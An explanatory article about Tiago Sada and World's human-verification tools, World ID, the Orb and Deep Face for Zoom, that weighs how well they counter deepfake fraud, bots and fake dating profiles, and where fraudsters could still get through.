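# Tiago Sada on defending against deepfakes: video call verification and human-verified platforms

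## Who is Tiago Sada, and what has he presented as an answer to deepfakes?

Tiago Sada is chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman and Alex Blania co-founded. The company develops the products of World, an identity and cryptocurrency project. The main product is World ID, a credential stored on a person's phone that lets them show an app they are human without giving their name. Sada's job includes explaining World ID in public, and since October 2024 World has offered it as a defence against deepfakes, among other uses.

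A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made with AI that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake". The techniques came out of computer vision research and, according to *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026), became cheap and widely accessible by the late 2010s. The most relevant harm here is impersonation, such as when a fraudster uses an executive's face on a video call to ask for a payment, as happened at the engineering firm Arup. One response is deepfake detection software, which examines video or audio for signs that AI made or altered it. World instead asks the person at the camera to prove that they are a living human who enrolled beforehand.

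Before joining Tools for Humanity, Sada co-founded and led Flinto, a financial services app that the micromobility company Grin acquired, according to Blockworks' *Tiago Sada*. That profile calls him head of product, engineering and design, while CoinDesk's *The Tech Guru Behind Worldcoin* (2023) calls him "head of product". He was chief product officer by November 2025, when he explained World ID in theCUBE's *Tiago Sada, Tools for Humanity* (2025), and still held the post in October 2026.

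Sada has done much of his explaining to people who distrust the Orb, World's iris camera. In May 2023, as the project launched its first consumer app, CoinDesk (2023) featured him answering privacy advocates. He was still answering them three years later in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), where he compares public reaction to the Orb with the reaction to Apple's Touch ID fingerprint reader, which also took time to win trust, and adds that "everything is open source and auditable." He is claiming that outsiders can check the system, which doesn't establish who has done so or what they found.

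### What happens at an Orb

The Orb is a sphere roughly the size of a football. It photographs the face and irises and checks that the subject is a living person, not a photo, mask or screen. Software then turns each iris pattern into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two photographs of the same eye never give quite the same code, because the light, eyelids and angle of gaze vary, so the system measures the share of positions at which two codes disagree. Codes from unrelated eyes disagree at about half of their positions, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye disagree at far fewer. If the new code is not close to any code from an earlier enrolment, the person counts as new and receives a verified World ID.

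World says the Orb signs the photographs cryptographically, sends them encrypted to the person's phone and keeps no copy. The phone can later use the signature to prove that a genuine Orb took the picture and that nobody has replaced it. The video call products depend on this stored face image. Face Auth compares it with a new selfie on the phone, and Deep Face adds the video from the call to the comparison.

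The duplicate check is harder to reconcile with privacy because it has to compare each new enrolment with data from every earlier one. World addresses this with multi-party computation, in which several organisations each hold a piece of the data that looks meaningless and calculate on the pieces. In Biometric Update's *World storms into US market, riding wave of relaxed regulations*, Martín Mazza, regional manager for Latin America at Tools for Humanity, said the system splits the proof into "different secrets" stored in databases that different universities maintain.

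A simplified version with single digits shows why the pieces reveal nothing. To hide the number 7, you pick two digits at random, say 4 and 9, and choose a third so that the total ends in 7. Here the third is 4, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Each of three parties gets one digit. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, and in this version neither do two, but all three together can recover it. They can also do arithmetic without recovering it. If each party adds its piece of one hidden number to its piece of another, the results are pieces of the sum, and nobody has seen either number. Comparing iris codes also requires multiplication and much more communication between the parties, but the principle is the same. At the end, they only need to combine their pieces of the answer, which is either match or no match.

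This supports the claim that Nusca reports, that there is no central database of individuals and that the company cannot read what it holds. It does not obviously support the broader one that Damien Kieran, World's chief privacy officer, made in April 2025, that "we do not store or keep any personal data." Pieces of iris codes do exist, the check could not run without them, and enough of the parties acting together could rebuild the codes. (Regulators have their own objections: IAPP's *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology* lists investigations in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain.)

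After enrolment, the person uses World ID from their phone. When an app requests proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the person has a valid credential without revealing which one. It comes with a nullifier, a code that the phone computes from its own secret and the request. Repeating the same action produces the same code, so an app that allows one use per credential can detect a second attempt. Different apps receive different codes, so they cannot use the codes to identify someone as the same person.

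### Three levels of checking

Not every World ID user has been to an Orb, which is easy to miss when a company announces that it "uses World ID". Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists three levels of assurance. The lowest is Selfie Check, in which the phone's camera takes a picture of the user's face and software runs a liveness check on it. At the middle level, the phone reads the chip in a government ID. The highest level is the Orb. Each company that adopts World ID decides which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*.

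Sada has been fairly open about the weakness of the lowest level, the selfie check. Fraudsters have long fooled such checks, and when TechCrunch raised the subject for *Sam Altman's project World looks to scale its human verification empire*, Sada called World's version one of the best available, then added, "But it has limits." He called this level "low friction", and the reporter seems right to have taken that to mean low security as well. The level exists because the Orb is inconvenient and World needs many more users than it can bring to one.

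The names have since changed. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes a Proof of Presence that uses a quick phone check, a Proof of Attributes that uses government credentials, and a Proof of Human that still requires an Orb. World promises uniqueness only with the Orb. A selfie can show a live face, and a passport chip can show that somebody issued the document, but not that its holder is unique, because a person with two nationalities may hold two passports.

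### Human, unique, authorised

Discussions of "proof of human" easily conflate three claims: that someone is human, that they are a unique human, and that they authorised a particular action.

Ticket sales show the difference between the first two claims. A tout with fifty accounts is human in all of them, so to stop the tout, a seller has to know that no two accounts belong to the same person. The third claim has become pressing because of AI agents, programs that browse, buy and send messages for their owners. An agent may have a real, unique person behind it and still place an order that person never approved. With Vercel, a company that hosts software, World built a step that requires a human to verify during an automated process and leaves a record that someone did. With Okta, which sells login systems, World is working on a way for websites to check whether a human is behind an agent.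 The Vercel step comes closer to showing authorisation because it links the human to a specific point in the process and not just to the agent.

In deepfake fraud, the victim needs to know whether the person on the video call is really the executive they appear to be. A criminal using an executive's face is human, may well have enrolled only once, and has certainly authorised what is happening, so checking those things would not expose the fraud.

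World ID does not prove a legal name by default. According to World's (2024) description of the feature at launch, a holder can add a passport and then prove their age, nationality or passport ownership without revealing their full identity. Sada told Axios that the system works more like a replacement for CAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, than like a traditional identity system. A basic World ID check would therefore let a deepfake fraudster through if they had enrolled honestly.

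Deep Face is meant to close that gap by comparing faces. Descriptions of it tend to go from claiming that a caller is "human" to claiming that the caller is "who they say they are". Nusca writes that the blue badge on a Zoom call signals both, and World promises in its April 2026 press release to confirm that the caller is "the real, verified human who is expected". A face match can establish that the person on screen is the person who once stood in front of the Orb, but tying that person to a name on a company's payroll takes a further link, such as the employer's own record of which employee enrolled.

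### The three San Francisco launches

World introduced most of these products at three events in San Francisco. Sada's part in them is clear only for the last.

Altman and Blania hosted the first, on 17 October 2024. The project dropped the name Worldcoin and showed a new Orb with 30% fewer parts. It also announced passport credentials, the multi-party system for iris codes, and Deep Face. BNN Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name and New Hardware* (2024) reports that Rich Heley, the chief device officer, told the audience that people would be able to order an Orb to their homes much as they order a pizza. The report's description of Deep Face as a "powerful new way to combat fraud" comes from a company statement. World's summary of the day does not mention Sada, and there is no good reason to credit him with introducing Deep Face.

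The second event, "At Last", took place on 30 April 2025. Thailand4's *World Unveils Game-Changing Tools* (2025) reported that Blania and Altman led it, though Blockworks' *Sam Altman's Worldcoin gets new Orb Mini and US launch* noted that Altman was on stage only briefly. Axios' *Sam Altman-backed World comes to the U.S* (2025) reported World's announcements that it would bring Orbs to six American cities and had partnered with Match Group, which owns Tinder, and the gaming company Razer. World also unveiled the Orb Mini, a portable device shaped like a phone.

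News Hub Asia published a photograph of Sada at the event, but the published accounts do not record anything he said there. The chapter list for the recording, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, shows about two minutes on the Orb Mini and just under five on World ID, Razer, Deep Face and Match Group together, with no speaker named for any of them. In Biometric Update's account of the event and its press conference, Blania explains the Orb Mini, Kieran discusses privacy, and Sada is not mentioned. The Orb Mini and the two partnerships come from the company whose product side he runs, but it would be a guess to say that he presented them.

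Sada had a much larger part in the third event, "Lift Off", on 17 April 2026. He co-hosted in place of Blania, who was unexpectedly in hospital for hand surgery. Altman spoke briefly about a world with more AI-generated material than human material, then handed over to Sada, who introduced the new version of World ID and said that a partnership with Amazon's cloud business was in the works. According to Biometric Update, Sada also said that 18 million users had used their credentials 150 million times, but in World's press release the following week he put the number of uses at more than 450 million. Neither source defines a "use", so the two figures may count different things, or one may be a mistake.

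In interviews around the event, he also told Axios, "When anything can be fake, you don't know who and what to trust." In WIRED's *Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder*, he said that large platforms were the way to make World ID mainstream and that social media companies interested him most.

Colleagues and partners presented much of the rest. Daniel Shorr, who works on applied research at Tools for Humanity, covered the rebuilt protocol, the privacy of Selfie Check and the tools for AI agents. Mark Van Ryswyk, Tinder's chief product officer, announced that the dating app was extending its World ID support to the United States. Tawanda Mahere, a product manager at World, presented the deepfake part of the programme, and said that detection tools generally analyse pixels and that Deep Face goes further by relying on hardware. Eric Yuan, the founder of Zoom, appeared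 by video with the verification icon in the corner of his window. A live deepfake of Blania appeared next, followed by the real Blania, who completed the selfie check from a hospital bed.

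## How does World check that the person on a video call is real?

Sada argues for verifying people because he expects deepfake detection to keep falling behind. A detector learns from existing fakes, so it may miss the output of a new generator. A forger can also run a fake through the detector, adjust the generator to lower the score, and repeat until the fake passes. World instead asks the caller for evidence that a forger would struggle to produce.

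Decent evidence supports the first half of that argument. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Purdue University study, tested 24 detectors on political images and videos shared on social media. Twelve were from academia, three from a US government programme and nine from companies. The best commercial tool on still images, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. The three commercial tools tested on video were right 77%, 75% and 45% of the time.

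About four in five of the videos were fake, so a program that labeled every video fake would have scored about 81.5%, higher than all three.

Accuracy depends on a tool's cut-off score, so the researchers also reported AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The best commercial tool reached 78% on video, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 85%. These tools can therefore tell fakes from real videos better than chance, but an ordinary user has no good way to choose a cut-off that would make use of this ability.

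The government detectors did worst, and one labelled fewer than 9% of the images correctly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the developers trained these tools on too few kinds of generator and may have stopped updating them, which fits Sada's point about learning from past fakes. The study gives less support to the rest of his argument because it used social media posts rather than live calls, left out audio, and did not train fakes against a detector. It also dates from September 2025, and both fakes and detectors have changed since.

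Deepfake detectors can also produce mostly false alarms on work calls, because nearly everyone on them is real. In a hypothetical example, one participant in 10,000 is a deepfake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real people. Over 10,000 participants, it would probably catch the fake, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. An identity check makes mistakes too, but a real person who fails one can try again.

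Zoom offers World's check but evidently still sees a need for deepfake detection. When it announced its partnership with Tools for Humanity, Zoom (2026) wrote that trust "cannot rely on a single method" and mentioned its own detection capabilities. In October 2026 it announced a deepfake risk detection tool that will analyse video and audio during a call and show a confidence indicator. Zoom expected to release the tool in December (Sugue, 2026).

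### From a selfie to a badge

Face Auth, the simpler of World's two face checks, runs on the phone. The holder takes a selfie in World App, and software checks that a living person is in front of the camera and compares the selfie with the signed face image from the Orb. Face-matching software generally turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists even if the lighting or haircut has changed, and accepts the match if the lists are close enough. A stricter cut-off keeps out more lookalikes but also rejects more genuine holders.

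Like Apple's Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone, Face Auth compares one face with one stored record and doesn't need to search a database of faces. But the owner of an iPhone creates the Face ID record on the phone, while the Face Auth record comes from an Orb and carries the Orb's signature. A thief who takes over the phone therefore cannot simply replace that record with one of their own face.

Deep Face adds the call. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, found the process in a sales deck, which calls it a "3-way match". On Zoom it works like this:

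1. The participant enrols once at an Orb, and the signed face image goes to their phone.
2. When they join a meeting, World App asks for a live selfie and compares it with the Orb image. This is Face Auth.
3. Zoom supplies a frame from the participant's video, the same picture that everyone else on the call sees. It does this through Realtime Media Streams, a service that passes live meeting data to other software.
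4. The software compares that frame with the other two pictures. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on the participant's video tile, where people who have never used World can see it too.

The check needs all three pictures. Without the selfie, a good deepfake of an enrolled person would match that person's Orb image, and nothing would show that the person was there. Without the frame from the call, a fraudster could pass Face Auth with their own face on their own phone while showing the meeting somebody else's. Without the Orb image, the selfie and the frame would only have to match each other, so a forger could use the same invented face for both.

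Zoom says that the confirmation happens on the participant's device and gives no personal data to Zoom or the other participants. Deep Face checks only the video, so it does not detect a cloned voice. Zoom's planned detector would analyze the audio.

A host can turn on a Deep Face Waiting Room, which keeps people out of the meeting until they pass verification. Participants can also ask one another to verify during the call, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*. That could be important in a fraud, because the person with reason to be suspicious may not be the host.

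One successful match also keeps the badge active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days, Torpey reports. This saves people from taking a selfie before every meeting, but it means the badge may reflect a match made hours or even weeks earlier.

### Two years from pilot to release

World first piloted Face Auth in September 2024 and announced Deep Face the following month. In its release that day, World described Deep Face in half a sentence as a tool to "combat online fraud" and did not name any calling app. World presented Deep Face briefly at the April 2025 event, but Zoom customers could not try it for another year.

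The Zoom partnership followed on 17 April 2026, when organisations were invited to join a beta. General release came on 18 October 2026, when Alex Blania presented the product, now called World ID for Zoom, at the Money20/20 finance conference as part of a package for banks and other financial firms. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, noted that World did not name a bank using it. Torpey specifies that the release was for Zoom's enterprise customers. It is therefore a tool for employers, and little help to a parent who gets a video call from what looks like their son asking for money.

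Such a call would quite likely come over FaceTime or WhatsApp, which people sometimes mention alongside Zoom as apps where Deep Face would work. There is no sign that either has adopted it. In April 2026 World called Zoom the first communications platform to build Deep Face into its meetings product, and the October release covered only Zoom. World probably could not add the same feature by itself, because it needs a frame from the call for the match and a place on the screen for the badge, and Apple and Meta control both in their own apps.

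### Replaying the Arup call

World's favourite example is the fraud at Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after joining a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. World used the case to promote the Zoom product in October 2026, so it seems fair to ask what the product would have done in that call.

The table shows what would happen if the same call took place on Zoom and the company had a rule that nobody releases money at the request of a participant without a badge. It covers each approach that one of the fraudsters, posing as a senior executive, might take.

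| What the fraudster tries | Orb image on the phone | Live selfie | Face on the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the executive, no World ID | None | None | Executive | No badge |
| Deepfake of the executive, fraudster's own World ID | Fraudster | Fraudster | Executive | No badge, because the call does not match |
| Own face, own World ID | Fraudster | Fraudster | Fraudster | Badge |
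| Own face during the check, deepfake afterwards | Fraudster | Fraudster | Fraudster, then executive | The badge may still be active |
| Deepfake of the executive, executive's stolen and unlocked phone | Executive | Has to pass as the living executive | Executive | Depends on the liveness check |

The first two rows are the Arup fraud as World describes it. The check would have stopped this fraud because the fraudsters would have needed a signed image of each person they were imitating, which no video generator can make, however good its deepfakes are.

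The Arup employee joined the call, though, so the fraudsters may well have been hosting it, and a fraudster who is hosting will not turn on the waiting room. They could also have moved the conversation to an app without Deep Face. In either case, the employee is protected only by following the rule that a missing badge stops the payment, even when the person without one appears to be the boss and is in a hurry.

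Such a rule is hard to keep without exceptions. An employer can put an Orb in the office for its own staff, but clients, outside lawyers and new suppliers also join calls, and many of them will never have enrolled. The Next Web (2026) points to the regulatory and reputational risk for a company that requires the scan. If the company lets guests in without a badge, a fraudster can pose as a guest. A fraudster can also pose as an executive who has lost their phone, a story that tends to work on helpful colleagues.

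The fourth row covers the stale badge. A fraudster passes the check with their own face, changes the display name, and turns on the deepfake when the important meeting starts. This seems possible under World's published description, in which one match covers an account for a day or more. A fresh check during the call should expose the deepfake, because the video frame would show the executive's face and wouldn't match the fraudster's Orb image. For large payments, it is therefore sensible to ask for a new check when the payment is requested and ignore any existing badge.

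No setting detects dishonesty or coercion when the person on the call is who they appear to be. All three pictures still match if the executive is stealing from the company, or if someone standing behind the laptop is threatening the executive.

### Does the badge name anyone?

A fraudster could still deceive the employee while using their own face, as in the third row of the table. The employee would see a stranger, but people often take instructions from strangers on calls. The fraudster could claim to be a lawyer from another office, and would have a real face and a genuine badge.

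Based on the published descriptions, the badge ties a face to an enrolled human but not to a named employee. Zoom offers its business customers confirmation that a participant is human and "matches their enrollment". That enrolment takes place at an Orb and does not require a name.

Deep Face checks whether the face on a video call is real, which is often enough because the viewer already knows whose face it is. If you have worked with your finance director for five years, you recognize the face and only need to know whether it is real. The check is much weaker in a first meeting with a new supplier or in a job interview, where nobody on the call knows what the person is supposed to look like.

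The Zoom account can help connect the badge to a named person, because the badge attaches to an account and, in a well-run company, the employer controls who has which account and what name it displays. But somebody who stole an employee's Zoom password might pass the check with their own face and World ID, and the badge would appear beside the employee's name. To prevent this, the system would have to store which World ID belongs with which account and reject any other.

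In a statement in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*, World describes a session feature that lets a business confirm that "the same verified human is present" throughout an interaction. This would show that today's caller is the same person as before, but someone still has to establish who that person was the first time. An employer with an Orb in its office could do this by checking each employee's staff card when they enrol.

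### "The face thing is probably going to break"

Sada has said that "the face thing is probably going to break", yet he is the product chief of a company that sells a face comparison. If AI can imitate any face, why would matching three pictures of the same face help?

Deep Face checks where the pictures of a face came from as well as whether they match. A forger can make the video on the call look like anyone, and can probably make a still image that would match the executive's Orb photograph, but cannot forge the Orb's signature on that image. The live selfie also has to come from a phone that holds the signed image, with a living person in front of it. If this is right, Deep Face will keep working against deepfakes that defeat face checks that accept any convincing picture from any camera.

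I find this a good reply as far as the Orb image goes.

The selfie is harder to verify because nothing signs it in advance. Verifying it depends entirely on the phone's liveness check, which is itself a kind of detector. Developers train the check on the masks, screens and synthetic videos they know about, and an attacker can practise against it, so Sada's argument against deepfake detection applies to it as well.

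Deep Face has advantages over a detector on the call. The app controls when the selfie is taken and uses the camera's own picture instead of compressed meeting video. An attacker also needs the victim's phone or World ID before the liveness check becomes the last obstacle. But Selfie Check, whose limits Sada admits, also relies on a liveness check. The Orb image makes Deep Face much stronger than Selfie Check against a stranger with a video generator, but that advantage is much smaller against someone who already has the victim's unlocked phone.

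The reply also depends on the selfie coming from the camera. An attacker who has modified the phone may be able to feed the app a synthetic video instead, without needing a mask or screen. Face ID has some protection against this because Apple controls both the phone and the sensor, which projects infrared dots to measure the depth of the face. World App has to run on many phones without such a sensor.

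Account recovery needs the same scrutiny. The version of World ID that World released in April 2026 supports several devices and lets people recover a lost account. Both features are sensible, but if a thief could use them to move someone's credential and signed image to another phone, they wouldn't need to steal the original phone.

An ordinary webcam cannot read irises well enough, so Deep Face compares only faces and is less precise than the Orb. The Orb can tell identical twins apart by their irises, but on a call, a twin with access to the other's phone might pass all three comparisons without using AI.

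## Did the Orb Mini and the dating and gaming partnerships spread human verification?

Deep Face and the badge that World offers on Tinder work only for people who have been to an Orb. That limits their usefulness, because a missing badge is a warning sign only where most real people have one.

Suppose that one dating profile in ten is fake and that no fake profile has a badge. If 95% of real users have badges, a profile without one has a 69% chance of being fake. If half have badges, the chance is 18%. If only one real user in 350 has a badge, the chance is 10.03%, so you learn almost nothing from a missing badge.

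Roughly one in 350 people in the United States and Canada had a World ID in early 2026. This estimate is based on a Wall Street Journal report, repeated by Axios, that about 1.1 million of World's 17.9 million users were in North America. The United States and Canada have about 383 million people, which gives a share of 0.29%. If the Journal's figure includes Mexico, where World also operates, the population is about 515 million and the share falls to 0.21%. World does not seem to have published a newer regional figure. The share is probably much higher among young people in San Francisco and lower among most other people.

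Apps have little reason to support a badge that hardly anyone holds, and without that support people have little reason to get one. World designed the Orb Mini to bring the camera closer to people, and partnered with Tinder and Razer to give them a reason to use it.

### A phone-shaped Orb

World showed the Orb Mini in April 2025. The device has two large sensors on the back, and Thomas Meyerhoff, a former Apple designer, helped design it. Its main purpose is to verify more people, not to make calls or run apps, and it is much easier to carry to a campus or a festival than a full-size Orb. Blockworks reported that World also expected it to serve one day as a payment terminal, letting shoppers look into it and pay from their World wallet. A company spokesperson said at the time that it was unclear what the device would eventually do.

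By December 2026, nineteen months later, there was still no sign that World had shipped the Orb Mini. In April 2026, World planned to make enrolment easier by putting more Orbs in three big cities and offering a service that brings an Orb to groups of users. In October, the highest level of proof still required a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes. World may still be working on the Mini, but the device has not visibly helped spread verification so far.

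### Where are the 7,500 Orbs?

World also fell behind with the full-size Orb. According to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman’s World Crypto Project Launches in US With Eye-Scanning Orbs* (2025), it planned to place 7,500 Orbs in American cities by the end of 2025, enough to serve 180 million Americans. The deadline is unclear, however, because *Sam Altman’s Eye-Scanning Orb That Verifies Humanness Starts US Rollout* (Jackson, 2025) gives it as summer 2027 at the latest.

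At the time, World had about 1,500 Orbs worldwide. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025) put the number of active Orbs at 1,510 in March 2025. In June, Damien Kieran, then World's chief privacy officer, told Fortune (2025) that there were 1,500 and that the company planned to ship 12,000 more. The crypto research firm Delphi Digital (2025) noted in July that World was producing fewer Orbs than it aimed to. The total was still reported as roughly 1,500 in April 2026. Even if all of them had been in the United States, World would have reached only a fifth of its American target, and it would need at least 6,000 more in little over a year to meet the later deadline.

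One cause is a shortage of parts. The Orb contains an Nvidia chip, and Trevor Traina, chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, has called these chips limited in supply, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman's Eye-Scanning ID Startup World Just Raised $52.5 Million*. Money is perhaps less of a problem. The World Foundation, the non-profit behind the project's cryptocurrency, sold $65 million of tokens in spring 2026 and planned to spend the proceeds on making Orbs, according to Biometric Update's *World raises $65M in token liquidation to fund more biometric Orbs* (2026). The foundation raised another $52 million in July.

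More Orbs might not have produced many more users. World went from 11.64 million verified people in March 2025 to 17.9 million in April 2026, or about 480,000 a month. Spread over 1,500 Orbs, that is about eleven people per Orb per day. An Orb produces an iris code within seconds, so the average Orb is idle for most of the day. Some are surely busy and others badly placed, but the average suggests that World lacks willing people within easy reach of an Orb more than it lacks capacity.

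Distance is certainly part of this. In *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*, Gil (2026) lists the need to travel to an Orb as an obstacle to adoption, alongside people's reluctance to give biometric data to a Silicon Valley billionaire. Sada's answer is to put Orbs closer to people. In April 2026 he told Axios that World would soon have enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within five or ten minutes of one. World has also put Orbs in shops in the United States and Japan. Concentrating Orbs in a few cities makes sense, because a badge can become common in one city's dating scene long before it is common across a country.

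Growth was still slowing. Protos calculated that World verified about 705,000 people a month from July 2024 to March 2025, well above the later rate of 480,000. In July 2026, a World Foundation press release, reproduced in Webull's *World Foundation Raises $52.5 Million to Expand Its World ID Infrastructure* (2026), gave a total of "more than 18 million" people verified by an Orb, hardly above the April figure. At 480,000 a month, the total would have passed 19 million. The release also reported that 39 million people had joined the network, so more than half of them had not been verified by an Orb.

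World originally wanted a billion users by 2023. It had less than 2% of that when Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026. The July release described a shift from building the network to "scaling utility", meaning more places to use a World ID. The partnerships now matter more because World needs them to attract people.

### Tinder, from Japan to the United States

Tools for Humanity calls dating "perhaps the most intuitive application for human verification", since people join a dating app to meet another person. World's partnership with Match Group began in Japan, where daters have historically valued safety and verification highly, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder to Pilot Biometric ID Verification in Japan*. Blockworks also listed Hinge and Match in the planned pilot, but Jackson described it as starting with Tinder, and the later expansion was for Tinder.

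That expansion came on 17 April 2026. WIRED described it as open to Tinder users worldwide who had already visited an Orb. In practice, that condition excludes most Tinder users. Tinder's help page, *World ID for age verification*, says Orbs are available only in select locations. Verified users can get what Tinder calls a Humanness Badge, which is optional and signals that a real, unique person is behind the account, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder*.

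Users who verify also receive five free boosts. Hoodline's *Stare Into Sam Altman's Eyeball Orb or Get Ghosted on Tinder* (2026) explains that a boost is a paid feature that temporarily shows a profile to up to ten times as many people. This is a clever incentive because it works even when nobody else has a badge. Users who don't care about proving to their matches that they are human may still want more people to see their profiles.

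Sada said the Japanese pilot went well, and Hoodline calls it successful. Neither World nor Match Group appears to have published how many people in Japan got the badge, or whether users there reported fewer fake profiles afterwards. Tinder expanded the pilot, which is some evidence that it was satisfied, but it may have been satisfied because users liked the free boosts or because the software caused no trouble.

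At the April event, Mark Van Ryswyk, Tinder's chief product officer, said that Tinder's earlier process typically took users half an hour and that the one built on World ID takes two minutes. Biometric Update reports this after mentioning World ID as an age check in Japan, so he was probably talking about the age check and not the badge. The two minutes probably don't include the trip to an Orb. A faster check may persuade more people to finish it, but its speed doesn't show that there is less catfishing, the practice of courting people under a false identity.

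### What the badge leaves out

Tinder has had another badge since 2020. To get it, a user takes a series of guided selfies, which software, with some human help, compares with the photos on their profile (Fortune, 2020). This addresses catfishing by people who look nothing like their pictures. But according to the Mozilla Foundation, one lawsuit claims that the feature "verified" a fake account made with the plaintiff's stolen photos.

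The Humanness Badge addresses a different problem. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it compares the Orb's face image with the profile photos. A catfish who has been scanned by an Orb could therefore earn the badge for a profile with someone else's pictures, leaving only the older photo check to detect the mismatch.

The Orb badge works best against people who run many fake profiles. Someone with a thousand profiles can give each one a different AI-generated face and may get some of them past a selfie check. If Tinder accepts each World ID for only one account, getting a badge for every profile would require a thousand people who have verified at an Orb. The operator could pay people to use their credentials, but that costs far more than generating faces. The one-account limit would also make it hard for someone Tinder had banned to return with a new badge.

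As long as the badge is optional, though, both of them can run profiles without one, like nearly everybody else on the app.

Romance scams are even harder to prevent with human verification. The scammer is often a real person who spends weeks winning someone's trust before asking for money, and a real person can get a badge. The badge might even help the scammer if users take "human" to mean "honest".

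### Razer

Razer makes gaming laptops, headsets, mice and webcams. According to Blockworks, its plans with World in spring 2025 included a "League of Humans" tournament and Orbs in Razer's shops, and it might also add Deep Face to its webcams. Putting Orbs in the shops would help with enrolment because gamers already visit them. The webcams could be useful well beyond gaming, because they might bring a face check to video calls without each calling app having to support it. Tools for Humanity also said it was concentrating on South Korea because so many people play games there.

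Games have a practical reason to check that each account belongs to a different person. Some operators run hundreds of accounts around the clock to collect in-game currency, which they sell. Banned cheaters can open a new account the same evening. Both would be much harder if a game required a World ID for each account and accepted each ID only once. If a banned player tried again, their phone would produce the same nullifier, and the game would recognise it.

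The check would not stop a verified player from using an aimbot, a program that aims for the player, and it might not detect someone who logs in and then leaves a bot to play. Catching either requires monitoring the play itself, which anti-cheat software does.

Blockworks named no game that would require a World ID, and neither World nor Razer seems to have published how many players enrolled through Razer or how many bots the partnership removed. In its July 2026 press release, World listed Zoom, Docusign, Okta, Vercel and Tinder among the platforms adopting World ID, but not Razer. The list wasn't complete, so the partnership may well still be active, but there is no public evidence that it has had much effect.

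### A free concert and 100,000 bots

Sada's most concrete example is a free concert where World tested its system. He says hundreds of thousands of bots tried to get in, and about 1,000 verified people claimed two tickets each. *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) appears to describe the same test. The musician Anderson .Paak used World's Concert Kit to reserve 1,000 tickets for verified humans, and it reportedly blocked more than 100,000 bot attempts. The two accounts differ on the number of tickets and perhaps the number of bots, and both seem to originate with World and its partners.

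If the story is broadly right, it shows that the gate can work. A limit of two tickets per person can be enforced when each person has only one credential, so a tout who wanted all 2,000 tickets would have needed 1,000 enrolled people to claim them.

The number of bots is harder to interpret. The system can detect requests without a valid World ID, but fans who have never used an Orb would also send such requests, and it is unclear how World told them apart from bots. Nobody seems to have run a comparable sale with ordinary protections, such as a limit per payment card, so the test can't show how much World ID added. It also provides little evidence about resale, because a verified fan can sell two tickets as easily as anyone else.

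A free show for 1,000 people is also much smaller than a stadium tour. Birchall writes that Ticketmaster received 3.5 billion requests in a day during the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. An artist who reserved every seat on an American tour for people with an Orb-verified World ID would keep out bots, but would also exclude more than 99% of the population. Reserving only a small block of tickets avoids this, but leaves the rest of the sale as open to bots as before.

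World also damaged its own case by promoting a partnership with Bruno Mars. The singer's team later said nobody had ever discussed one with them.

### Is it optional?

Sada's position is that verification should be optional and that platforms should reward the people who choose it. World's consumer offers mostly fit this description. Tinder gives boosts, some Shopify merchants have offered deals to World ID holders, and World itself has given new users cryptocurrency and trial subscriptions to Netflix and Apple TV. (Regulators have questioned whether consent is free when someone is paying for it.)

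Rewarding verified users can still disadvantage people who choose not to verify. Attention on a dating app is limited, so when verified users get boosts, other profiles get a little less of it. Five boosts will do little harm, but if Tinder always ranked verified profiles higher, users without a badge might soon feel they had no real choice, even though verification was optional.

Some uses go further and require verification for entry. Jackson mentions Reddit threads and Discord channels that only World ID holders can use, and .Paak's tickets worked the same way. A Zoom host can keep people in a waiting room until they verify. Companies, not World, choose when to require proof, as Jeff John Roberts notes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*. The financial firms adopting the system will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees who have never used one.

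Traina, Sada's colleague, expects this kind of requirement to spread. He told Birchall that employers will soon want to protect their staff from what he calls "the bot disease". He thinks they will ask for a verified digital identity before anyone can send an internal message, use workplace software or even enter the building. World could keep to Sada's principle by compelling nobody itself while its customers compel their staff, but that distinction would matter little to an employee.

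Sada has compared the Orb to both Face ID and Touch ID. Some users covered the sensor with tape at first, he said, and "then we got used to it." But iPhone owners who dislike Face ID can type a passcode instead. A company that adopts World ID can similarly accept a passport or a selfie in place of the Orb, though the check is weaker. Deep Face has no fallback because it needs a signed image that only an Orb can make. An employee who refuses the Orb will stay in the waiting room unless the host makes an exception.

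## Have independent observers found these tools effective?

Nobody independent of World appears to have published a test of how often Face Auth or Deep Face lets an impostor through, and World does not seem to have published an error rate for either. The outside evidence consists of security audits that the project commissioned, opinions from journalists, analysts and a competitor, and rulings on whether World collected people's data lawfully. None of it settles whether the checks work, because a face check's accuracy is separate from whether it protects privacy or complies with the law.

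### The missing test

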